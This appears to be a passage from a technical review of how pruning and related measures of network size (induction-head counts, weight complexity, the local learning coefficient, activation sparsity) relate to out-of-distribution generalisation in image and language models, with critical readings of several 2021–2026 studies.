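Removing parts of a trained network tests whether it needs them on OOD inputs. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) examined how pruning affects image classifiers beyond their accuracy on ordinary test images. It defined a network's prune potential as the largest fraction of the network that pruning can remove while keeping performance the same to within a small margin, which was half a percentage point in one set of tests.

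Prune potential is closely related to effective size. For example, a hypothetical network might keep its accuracy on ordinary pictures with up to 80% of its weights removed, but on noisy pictures with only up to 30% removed. It would then need 20% of its weights for the ordinary pictures and 70% for the noisy ones. Liebenwein and colleagues found that prune potential varied greatly between test sets and was significantly lower on harder ones. They tested networks including several ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, on shifts that included random noise and changes in weather, brightness and contrast.

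Existing methods could remove 89% of the weights of one ResNet without reducing its accuracy on ordinary pictures. But pruned networks like this one lost more accuracy under small shifts in the data than the full networks did. The methods ranked weights or filters by their size, or by the strength of their signals on a small batch of ordinary pictures, so shifted data did not affect what they removed. Similarly, many of the pruned BERT models described earlier kept their accuracy on MNLI but lost it on HANS.

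Liebenwein and colleagues advise against any pruning if unexpected shifts may occur. They recommend pruning to the full extent only if an engineer can account for all the shifts during training and pruning.

However, they retrained each network after every round of pruning, so its final accuracy also reflects the extra training. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) show in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* that when pruning improves accuracy on held-out data, the smaller size cannot fully account for the improvement. Part of it comes from the extra training, which helps the network fit its training data better, while the smaller size reduces the harm done by noisy examples.

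### When removing a part helps

Removing parts of a network can also raise OOD accuracy, which is compatible with the losses in *Lost in Pruning*, as a small example shows. Suppose a network distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds by adding the outputs of two heads. One head uses the bird itself and adds 2 towards the correct answer. The other uses the background and adds 3 towards the type of bird that usually appears there. The table shows the total in favour of the correct answer.

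| Heads kept | Usual background | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5, right | −1, wrong |
| Bird head only | 2, right | 2, right |
| Background head only | 3, right | −3, wrong |

Either head is enough on ordinary pictures, so ID accuracy doesn't show which is better. A method that removes the weaker head would keep the background head, and the network would still fail on pictures with the opposite background. A few labelled pictures of that kind would show which head to keep. Each subnetwork contains one head, so size doesn't explain why they generalise differently.

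A component that matters only for unusual inputs can look useless on ordinary data, and removing it then causes a loss of OOD accuracy like those in *Lost in Pruning*. But removing a component improves OOD accuracy when its contribution is misleading on the shifted inputs.

In *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on real networks. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They used Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which about 95% of the training examples show the bird against its usual background. This correlation doesn't hold in the OOD test. They then kept only one attention head and scaled up its output to make up for the missing ones, without further training.

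OOD accuracy rose from 83.4% to 85.7%, only slightly more than the variation between runs, while ID accuracy stayed at about 96.5%. In a second version, Nicolicioiu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes the heads to respond to different aspects of the picture. Keeping one head then raised OOD accuracy from 83.9% to 88.0%, with much less variation. Removing heads therefore helps more when training has separated useful and misleading information more cleanly.

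They also used pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. In training, the digit usually indicated which vehicle was shown. When the researchers removed this correlation, the heads that were good at predicting the vehicle were poor at predicting the digit, and vice versa. The diversity term made this separation sharper.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues picked the head with the highest accuracy on a validation set of labelled OOD pictures from the test distribution, and they describe the result as an upper bound on what a practical selection method could achieve. The experiment shows that a trained network can contain a head that generalises better than the whole network, but it doesn't provide a way to find that head without OOD data.

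### Removing whole layers

Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026), in *TAPIOCA*, report a similar effect for entire transformer layers. At each step, their method tests the removal of each remaining layer and drops the one whose removal most improves accuracy on a validation set. It stops when no removal improves accuracy. The remaining weights do not change.

The first experiment used a 12-layer transformer that takes several points on a line $y = ax + b$ and predicts $y$ for a new $x$. In training, $a$ and $b$ were between −1 and 1. On lines from this range, removing any layer made the predictions worse. When $a$ and $b$ ranged from −3 to 3, removing three of the twelve layers reduced the average squared error by about 20%.

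The improvement was small, and pruning made the network much less accurate on lines from the training range. A version pruned for the range from −2 to 2 had an error of 0.034 on that range, compared with 0.041 for the full network. On lines from the training range, pruning raised the error from 0.000008 to 0.012, nearly 1,500 times as high. The pruned network's error on the wider range was also about 4,000 times the full network's error on training-range lines, so it had not learned to handle steeper lines.

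Some other shifts gave larger gains. Sharma and colleagues took a transformer trained on polynomials and tested it on the bell-shaped curve $y = 1/(1 + 25x^2)$. Removing six of the transformer's twelve layers reduced the error by 61%.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers, on mathematics problems with worked solutions. The OOD test was a set of mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Removing five or six layers (the paper gives both numbers) raised accuracy from 36.7% to 44.1%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.7%. On MATH500, the ID test, the full model scored 87.5%, and removing layers never raised the score.

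The Llama result should be treated with caution for three reasons. First, the fine-tuning data included each MATH500 problem ten times, so the ID score measures performance on problems the model had already seen. Removing a layer may have hurt performance because it disturbed memorised solutions.

Second, fine-tuning on mathematics may have weakened an ability the model already had, and removing layers may have partly restored it. Sharma and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama model on computer code. With all its layers, that version scored 43.0% on the MMLU mathematics questions, almost as high as the mathematics version after pruning.

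Third, the search chose which layers to remove using labelled data from the shifted distribution. To remove five of 32 layers, it compares $32 + 31 + 30 + 29 + 28 = 150$ shortened models. Some of these will do well on a validation set by luck, so only accuracy on separate questions gives a fair estimate of the gain.

The effect also appeared in GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model. After the model was fine-tuned on mathematics, removing layers with the method raised its accuracy on the MMLU questions from 47.0% to 54.0%. These questions are less clearly OOD for this model, because the paper's text calls them the ID test while its results table lists them as OOD.

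### Distances inside the network

Sharma and colleagues explain the improvement in terms of the network's internal vectors. At each layer, they measured the distance between the last token's vector and those of earlier tokens. These distances differed between out-of-distribution and in-distribution inputs, and some layers increased the difference. Removing the chosen layers brought the out-of-distribution distances closer to the in-distribution ones.

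In the first experiment with straight lines, the OOD distances were too large, and removing the chosen layers reduced them. Any change that shrinks the vectors might have helped, so Sharma and colleagues trained a network on values of $a$ and $b$ between 1 and 2 and tested it between −1 and 1. This time, removing the chosen layers increased the distances, again bringing them closer to their usual level.

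They also tried to show that the distances affect accuracy. Removing layer 23 of the Llama model raised its accuracy on high-school mathematics questions from 36.0% to 37.8%. Keeping the layer and adding a matrix that approximately reverses its effect gave 37.5%. Random matrices that kept the vectors at about the same length reduced accuracy to near chance. But a matrix that reverses the layer cancels everything the layer does, including effects unrelated to distances, so the result shows that the layer's output was harmful on these questions but not that the distances were the cause.

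Another test weakened a layer gradually instead of deleting it. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 36.7% with the layer at full strength to 37.8% at 40% strength and 38.9% with the layer removed. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on an abrupt change to the network's structure.

### Pruning without pictures from the new domain

These gains would be more useful if an experimenter could choose the parts to remove without seeing OOD data. Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, attempt this for ResNet-50, an image classifier. One of their benchmarks, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They train the network on three of these domains and test it on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn.

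After training, the method freezes the weights and learns a mask over individual weights, using correct labels from the training domains. It also compares the corrections each weight would receive from the different domains. It favours keeping weights that all the domains would push in the same direction and removing those they would push in different directions, on the assumption that the latter encode something specific to one domain.

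For each pair of domains $m$ and $n$, let $a_{mn}$ be 1 if they agree on the direction and −1 if they don't. With $K$ domains, the sensitivity score is

$$S = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{m<n} a_{mn}$$

With three domains, $S$ is −1 if all agree. If one disagrees with the other two, the sum is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, and $S$ is $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The method averages $S$ over many batches and subtracts a multiple of this average from the number that controls whether the mask keeps the weight.

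The table gives OOD accuracy on five benchmarks. For the last column, Sazdar and colleagues also chose the sparsity without OOD data, by picking the checkpoint that did best on held-out images from the training domains.

| Benchmark | Full network | 40% of weights removed | Sparsity chosen on training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 87.8% | 87.0% (63% removed) |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 73.6% (79% removed) |
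| OfficeHome | 67.7% | 69.9% | 64.2% (74% removed) |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% (73% removed) |
| DomainNet | 43.6% | 43.9% | 43.9% (76% removed) |

At 40% sparsity, accuracy rises by about two points on PACS and OfficeHome, changes little on VLCS and DomainNet, and falls by three points on TerraIncognita, which consists of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. The average over the five benchmarks rises from 65.7% to 65.9%. The gain on PACS is uncertain because the paper reports the full network's accuracy as 85.7% in one table and 84.4% in another.

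When the sparsity is also chosen without OOD data, average accuracy falls to 63.2%, below that of the full network. Accuracy on the training domains stays high over a wide range of sparsities, so it is a poor indicator of whether the network has lost something it needs on other domains. Liebenwein and colleagues found the same problem. The mask can improve OOD accuracy at some sparsities, but ID data don't reliably show which ones.

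### The same number of weights, different results

Sazdar and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which weights to remove from the same network. On PACS, with 80% of the weights removed, their method reached an OOD accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 46.9% for removing the smallest weights and 10.3% for removing weights at random. All three pruned networks had the same number of weights, so that number alone is a very poor predictor of how well a pruned network generalises.

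The comparison is not entirely fair, because their mask is trained for up to 100,000 steps with correct labels, while the other two methods rank or draw the weights without training. A mask over millions of weights can hold a lot of information, so the improvement over the full network might come from this extra training.

One of their own experiments gives some evidence for this. When they left out the comparison between domains and trained the mask on labels alone, the results at low sparsity were almost the same. The domain scores made a clear difference only at high sparsity, where it is harder to remove weights without damage. Some of the gains at moderate sparsity may therefore have little to do with removing domain-specific weights. Training the full network for the same number of extra steps would be a useful control.

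Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, also find that which connections a network has matters more than how many it has. They study whether a network is compositional, meaning that it builds its output from reusable parts. Many researchers expect compositional networks to cope better with new combinations of familiar things.

Do and colleagues study networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, a butterfly or an apple. Each network receives the position of a point and returns the colour there. To score a network, they change each of its non-zero weights slightly, one at a time, and use a model that can interpret images to check whether the result still shows the same subject. The score is the share of these weights that pass the test.

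They pruned the networks by finding pairs of neurons in the same layer that respond almost identically, deleting one of each pair and retraining. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on all three pictures, while those pruned by similarity scored above zero on each.

Do and colleagues also varied depth, adding or removing up to three layers while keeping the pruning method the same. The score peaked at a depth that differed from picture to picture, and fell in both shallower and deeper networks. If compositional structure does help with generalisation, adding layers may not consistently help or hurt it.

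They offer a theory of why the best range is so narrow, but part of it conflicts with their own figures. They argue that nearly all solutions are compositional at the best width and depth, but their formula gives a share of at most 4.7% even in the simplest case they list. More importantly for OOD generalisation, each network only has to draw one picture, so the experiment does not test whether it can handle new inputs. A high score means that the picture survives small changes to the weights.

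### Changing the size without changing the rule

None of these pruning experiments isolates effective size. When pruning raises accuracy a lot, as it did for Llama on the MMLU questions, the smaller network does not reproduce the original's behaviour, so it does not show that the full model had a small effective size on those questions.

Steering by initialisation has a different limitation. It changes how many layers a network uses by changing the solution the network learns, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the number of layers used from the effect of the solution.

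A cleaner experiment would change how many components carry a rule without changing the rule. Sager and colleagues came close on modular addition, where they spread the same method over many more neurons, but they tested only ID generalisation. Repeating the experiment on a task with a real OOD test, such as sorting longer lists, would show whether the number of components affects OOD generalisation when the rule stays the same.

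## Observations of larger networks trained on natural data

None of the studies covered here prunes a model with more than a billion parameters at successive checkpoints and compares its effective size with its OOD accuracy. Researchers have measured other quantities in larger models, and these are easy to confuse with effective size.

| Quantity | What it counts | Largest model measured | Largest model followed through training |
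|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Attention heads that carry one skill | 7B | 7B |
| Removable heads | Heads that a model can lose on a set of tasks | 66B | None |
| Complexity of the weights | Length of a description of the weights | 1B | 1B |
| Local learning coefficient | Ways of changing the weights that affect the loss | 3M | 3M |
| Concentration of activity | Share of activity in the largest coordinates, for one input | 70B | A toy model |
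| Changed weights | Weights that training updates | 1.5B | Fixed in advance |

### A few heads for one skill

Language models can continue a pattern that has appeared once in a text. If "Dr Okafor" appears early on and "Dr" appears again later, "Okafor" is a likely next word. Induction heads help with this by attending from the second "Dr" to the word that followed the first.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in models with 124 million to about a billion parameters. Xu tested the models on 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing a pair A B and ending with a second A, so that the correct next token was B. A head counted as an induction head if it gave B at least 50 times as much attention as it gave the average other token. Xu then zeroed the outputs of all these heads and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of random heads in the same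 layers.

| Model | Heads in total | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 144 | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

For GPT-2, Xu chose the six heads by how much their outputs varied with the input, and only three were induction heads. OLMoE has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token.

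The number of induction heads doesn't grow with the size of the model, but it depends heavily on the threshold. Pythia 1B has three induction heads at a threshold of 50, six at 30 and eleven at 10. The count therefore varies as much with the threshold in this one model as it does across all the models.

Accuracy was also very low before Xu removed any heads. OLMo 1B got 20 of the 2,000 sequences right. It got one right after Xu removed its induction heads, and 44 after Xu removed random heads instead. In Pythia 1B, removing different random sets of eleven heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36%, and Xu could not explain the highest figure. Induction heads seem to matter on ordinary text as well. Removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced its accuracy at predicting repeated words in web pages 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

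These counts are not effective sizes, which depend on whether a group of heads is enough without the rest. Removing a group only tests whether the model can do the task without it. Three heads are not enough in Pythia 1B, because its induction heads rely on other heads that attend to the previous token. These let a later head find the word that came after "Dr". When Xu removed eight previous-token heads, none of them an induction head, accuracy fell to zero.

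Xu also estimates that 17% to 19% of heads have an identifiable specialised function in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The procedure nearly guarantees this result, because Xu examined only the top-ranked 21% of heads in each model and could assign most of them to a known type. A second method gave about 18% for two of these models, but 5% for OLMo 1B and 27% for OLMoE.

### A narrow circuit and a broader one

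One of Xu's experiments includes an OOD test. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories with six seeds. Some of the training texts included a secret code word and, later, a prompt for it. The test used longer gaps between the code word and the prompt, and added distracting tokens.

With one seed, the model relied on four heads in its first layer. Removing them cut ID accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers hardly changed it. With another seed, the model used the same four heads and four more in the last two layers, and removing either group roughly halved its accuracy. Xu reports that the second model reached 66% on the OOD test, while the first reached 33%.

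This is weak support for the BERT result, in which better generalisation needed more heads, because Xu compares only two seeds and OOD accuracy varied more within one run than between the two. The model with the narrower circuit scored 94% on the OOD test at step 800 and 22% at step 4,000. Removing the same four heads badly damaged ID accuracy at both steps, so OOD accuracy fell without any obvious change in the size of the circuit.

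### Heads that leave the circuit

In a second paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through the training of the three largest models. Most of the heads present at the end of training had appeared very early. Two of Pythia 1B's three had passed the threshold after about 2% of training, and two of OLMo 1B's three after 0.3%.

The number of induction heads then changed little, although the set of heads did change. Xu compared the first set of heads to pass the threshold with the final set. In all three models, about a third of the heads that were in at least one set were in both. In OLMo, later heads joined the first one without replacing it. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads gave the target 165 and 156 times as much attention as other tokens when they first appeared. By the end, one gave it only three times as much and the other no more than average.

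Effective size could stay constant during such a change, because it measures how many components a network needs but not which ones. Xu therefore removed the early heads at two points in training. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that later lost the induction pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when the circuit first formed, but had no clear effect at the end of training. This resembles the parity networks, where the neurons that dominated early in training later became inactive.

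In OLMoE, removing the corresponding heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end of training. By then, the two strongest heads had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which is also useful for induction. Early heads can therefore remain necessary after their attention pattern changes, somewhat as BERT's word-matching heads became important for a better solution. Xu did not measure OOD accuracy in these models, so the results don't show how replacing heads affects it.

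Xu also found that many heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text. By the end of training, 58% of heads in Pythia 1B, 81% in OLMo and 76% in OLMoE met Xu's criterion for a sink. In OLMo, the share jumped from 7% to 70% between two consecutive checkpoints.

If a head always attends only to the first token, its output is nearly constant, and replacing that output with its average should do little harm. The spread of attention sinks could therefore reduce effective size. But Xu's criterion for an attention sink is loose, requiring a head to give the first token only about a tenth of its attention on sequences of 256 tokens. One head in Pythia 410M that met the criterion was also an induction head, and removing it alone halved the model's induction accuracy. Pruning the attention sinks at each checkpoint would show how many of them the model still needs.

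### Removing heads from a 66-billion-parameter model

An older study comes closer to measuring effective size in a large model, though only after training. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) removed parts of OPT-66B, a language model with 64 layers of 72 attention heads each. They tested it on 14 tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. The prompts contained zero, one or five examples, and the model's weights did not change.

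Bansal and colleagues scored each head by how sensitive the model's error was to it, much as Michel and colleagues had done, and removed the lowest-scoring heads in steps of 10%. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads. They could remove only about 20% of the MLP layers without much loss of average accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, and only about 10% when it contained some.

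Removing both 70% of the heads and 20% of the MLP layers cut about 24 billion parameters and lowered average accuracy by five points when the prompt contained no examples. This drop exceeds the three-point limit that Bhaskar and colleagues used for BERT. Removing 70% of the heads raised accuracy on two tasks, so the smaller model's behaviour differed from the original's.

The remaining 30% amounts to about 1,400 heads, compared with three to eleven in Xu's experiments. The two results are compatible because Xu counted heads whose removal destroys one narrow skill, whereas Bansal and colleagues counted heads that are enough, together with the MLP layers, for a varied set of tasks. The ranking scores each head separately and doesn't account for interactions, so a better search might have found a smaller set that is enough.

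Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a ranking of heads from one task works on another. When they used the ranking from a long reading-comprehension task to remove half the heads, accuracy on two common-sense tasks hardly changed, but it fell sharply when they removed 70%. They also averaged the rankings from all 14 tasks and applied the result to two new tasks. The averaged ranking did almost as well as a task-specific one on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, but less well on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage.

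These tests measure how well a choice of heads transfers between tasks, but not whether the full model had learned a rule that generalises. Bansal and colleagues suggest that large language models may be under-trained, since so many heads seem unnecessary. If so, effective size might rise with further training. Bansal and colleagues studied only the finished model.

### Simpler weights after the loss has levelled off

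Some measures use only a model's weights, so they can track a large model through training without pruning. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) estimate the length of the shortest computer program that prints all the weights. No method can calculate this length exactly in general, so they add up estimates for small pieces of the weights.

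They first round every weight to one of 256 levels and write the level as eight binary digits. The first digits of all the weights form one grid of zeros and ones, the second digits form another, and so on. They cut each of these grids, called bit-planes, into blocks of four by four and look up each block's complexity in a table. Researchers built the table by running huge numbers of very simple programs, and a block has low complexity if many of them print it. The total is

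$$C = \sum_{\text{bit-planes}} \; \sum_{\text{distinct blocks } b} \big( K(b) + \log_2 n_b \big)$$

where $K(b)$ is the complexity of block $b$ and $n_b$ is how often it occurs in that bit-plane. Repeating a block adds little to the total. Dividing the total by the value for random weights gives a ratio near 1 for weights without any detectable structure.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues applied this to saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to a billion parameters. At every size, the complexity of the first bit-plane barely changed while the training loss fell, then decreased once the loss levelled off. They compare this with a small network that learned addition modulo 97, whose complexity stayed high until its held-out loss reached zero, after which the complexity fell. DeMoss and colleagues also saw compressed length fall when small transformers generalised.

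But the Pythia result may have nothing to do with generalisation. The addition network fitted its training data long before it could handle new examples, whereas the Pythia models went through their data only once and so had little chance to memorise it. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues compared complexity only with training loss, which had already levelled off before the late fall in complexity. That fall therefore did not come with a large improvement on ordinary text, and without an OOD test we cannot tell whether anything else improved.

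A few very large weights could also produce such a fall. Suppose one of a layer's weights is 1 and the rest lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The rounding levels must cover the range from −0.1 to 1, so the first digit only shows whether a weight is above 0.45. That digit is zero for every weight except one, so the bit-plane looks extremely simple. Clipping the largest weights before rounding can limit this effect. When Bakhtiarifard and colleagues tested 100 image models, the median complexity of the first bit-plane was 35% of the random value without clipping and 89% when they clipped the most extreme 0.1% of weights.

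Even if complexity fell reliably, the model would not necessarily be using fewer parts. For example, a layer whose weights are all identical has a very short description, but the network may depend on every neuron in it.

### A falling coefficient with worse OOD performance

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the local learning coefficient, the measure described earlier that is low if the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss. They let the weights drift randomly around a checkpoint, with a penalty for moving too far away, and recorded how much the loss rose on average. Their estimate is

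$$\hat\lambda = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] - \ell(w^*) \right)$$

where $w^*$ is the checkpoint, $w$ is a nearby setting of the weights, $\ell$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the drift favours low loss.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient while training a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of attention heads. Training divided into five stages, separated by points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned common phrases of three or four tokens. It developed heads that attend to the previous token in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. They could not identify any change in the fifth.

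The coefficient fell during the third stage, even though the model was building part of its induction circuit. A model can therefore gain a new mechanism while this measure of complexity falls. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to how the heads interact, but they did not establish the cause.

Their second model is even smaller and uses synthetic data, but they report its OOD performance. It is a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that takes several points from a random linear function and predicts the function's output for a new input. At first it predicted zero regardless of the examples, but by step 40,000 it had learned to use them.

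Over the next 280,000 steps, the coefficient fell considerably. Predictions for typical inputs kept improving, but those for unusually large inputs got worse. Many weights in the final rescaling step went to zero over the same period, so the output depended on only a few coordinates of the model's internal vector. Changes to many other weights then had no effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the coefficient's fall.

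This is a counterexample to the idea that a network becomes more general as it becomes simpler. The model seems to have specialised in inputs of the usual size. Some of what it stopped using may have helped with larger inputs, although the experiment does not test this directly. Pruning the model at each stage would show whether its effective size fell too.

### Concentrated activity on harder questions

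The word "sparse" can also describe a network's response to a single input. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) study the last hidden state (the final token's vector after the last layer) and call it sparse if a few of its coordinates are much larger than the rest. The sparsity of a pruned network, by contrast, is the fraction of components removed.

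Their main measure is Top-k energy. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, let $T_k(h)$ be the $k$ percent of coordinates that are furthest from zero. Then

$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k(h)} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

For a vector with the ten coordinates 6, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the squares add up to 50 and the largest coordinate contributes 36, so the Top-10% energy is 72%. If all ten coordinates were equal, it would be 10%.

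Jin and colleagues tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that the last hidden states were more concentrated when inputs were harder. In Qwen2.5-7B, each of three measures of concentration had a correlation above 0.89 in absolute value with the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They note that the pattern is noisy for individual problems and clear only across a whole dataset.

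They repeated the test on 10,000 problems from a larger collection, DeepMath-103K, and report probabilities below $10^{-117}$ that such a strong correlation would arise by chance. With so many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to give a probability this small, so difficulty might explain only about 5% of the variation between problems.

Three other kinds of difficulty also made the last hidden state more concentrated: giving multiple-choice questions 15 or 20 options instead of ten, contradicting facts the model had learned, and lengthening the prompt. The first and third partly overlap, because adding options also makes the prompt longer.

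To see how the pattern develops, Jin and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial set of facts and rules. For example, one rule might be that if x is related to y and y to z in certain ways, then x has a third relation to z. Concentration rose and then fell as the model mastered its training data. It stayed higher for inputs that required unfamiliar combinations of rules. They also derived this rise and fall mathematically in a simplified model with weight decay. They did not track the large language models during training.

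The last hidden state is a sum of contributions from all the layers, so its concentration does not measure how many components the model uses. If a hundred heads each add a small amount to the same coordinate, the result is as concentrated as possible, yet the model may need all of them. A single MLP layer could also write equal amounts to every coordinate, giving the least concentrated result possible. To find out whether the model needs fewer components for harder questions, an experimenter would have to remove components and test it on easy and hard questions.

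### Changing a few weights while using all of them

A model may also need to change very few of its weights to learn a new task. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Adewuyi and colleagues updated only a random subset of the weights, chosen before training.

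On mathematics problems and sorting names alphabetically, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at least as well with 1% of their weights trained as with all of them trained. With 0.05%, the results were similar or, in some cases, slightly worse. Performance dropped sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. Training the smaller subsets required much higher learning rates and collapsed more often.

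The choice of weights hardly mattered. Adewuyi and colleagues tried 20 random subsets in each setting, each containing 1% of the weights, and nearly all worked, even though any two shared very few weights. They suggest that each training step can change the model's behaviour in only a small number of ways, so almost any large enough set of weights can produce the necessary change. For the smaller model on the sorting task, they estimate that about 44 directions account for nearly all of the effect.

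These results don't mean that the model works with 1% of its weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\Delta$ the changes that training makes, and $m$ a mask with a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 for every other. Multiplying entry by entry, the two procedures give

$$\theta_{\text{trained}} = \theta_0 + m \odot \Delta, \qquad \theta_{\text{pruned}} = m \odot \theta_0$$

Training only the weights inside a mask leaves the others at their original values, and they still help to produce every answer, whereas pruning sets them to zero. With a random 1% mask, the trained model keeps all 1.5 billion weights, while the pruned one has only 15 million and would almost certainly produce nonsense.

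This also explains why random subsets work here but failed in the lottery-ticket experiments on grokking. Minegishi and colleagues removed the weights outside their mask, so the remaining weights had to perform the task alone, whereas Adewuyi and colleagues kept a capable pretrained model and adjusted a subset of its weights.

A small update could still change effective size considerably, for example by bringing into use heads that the model already had but ignored.
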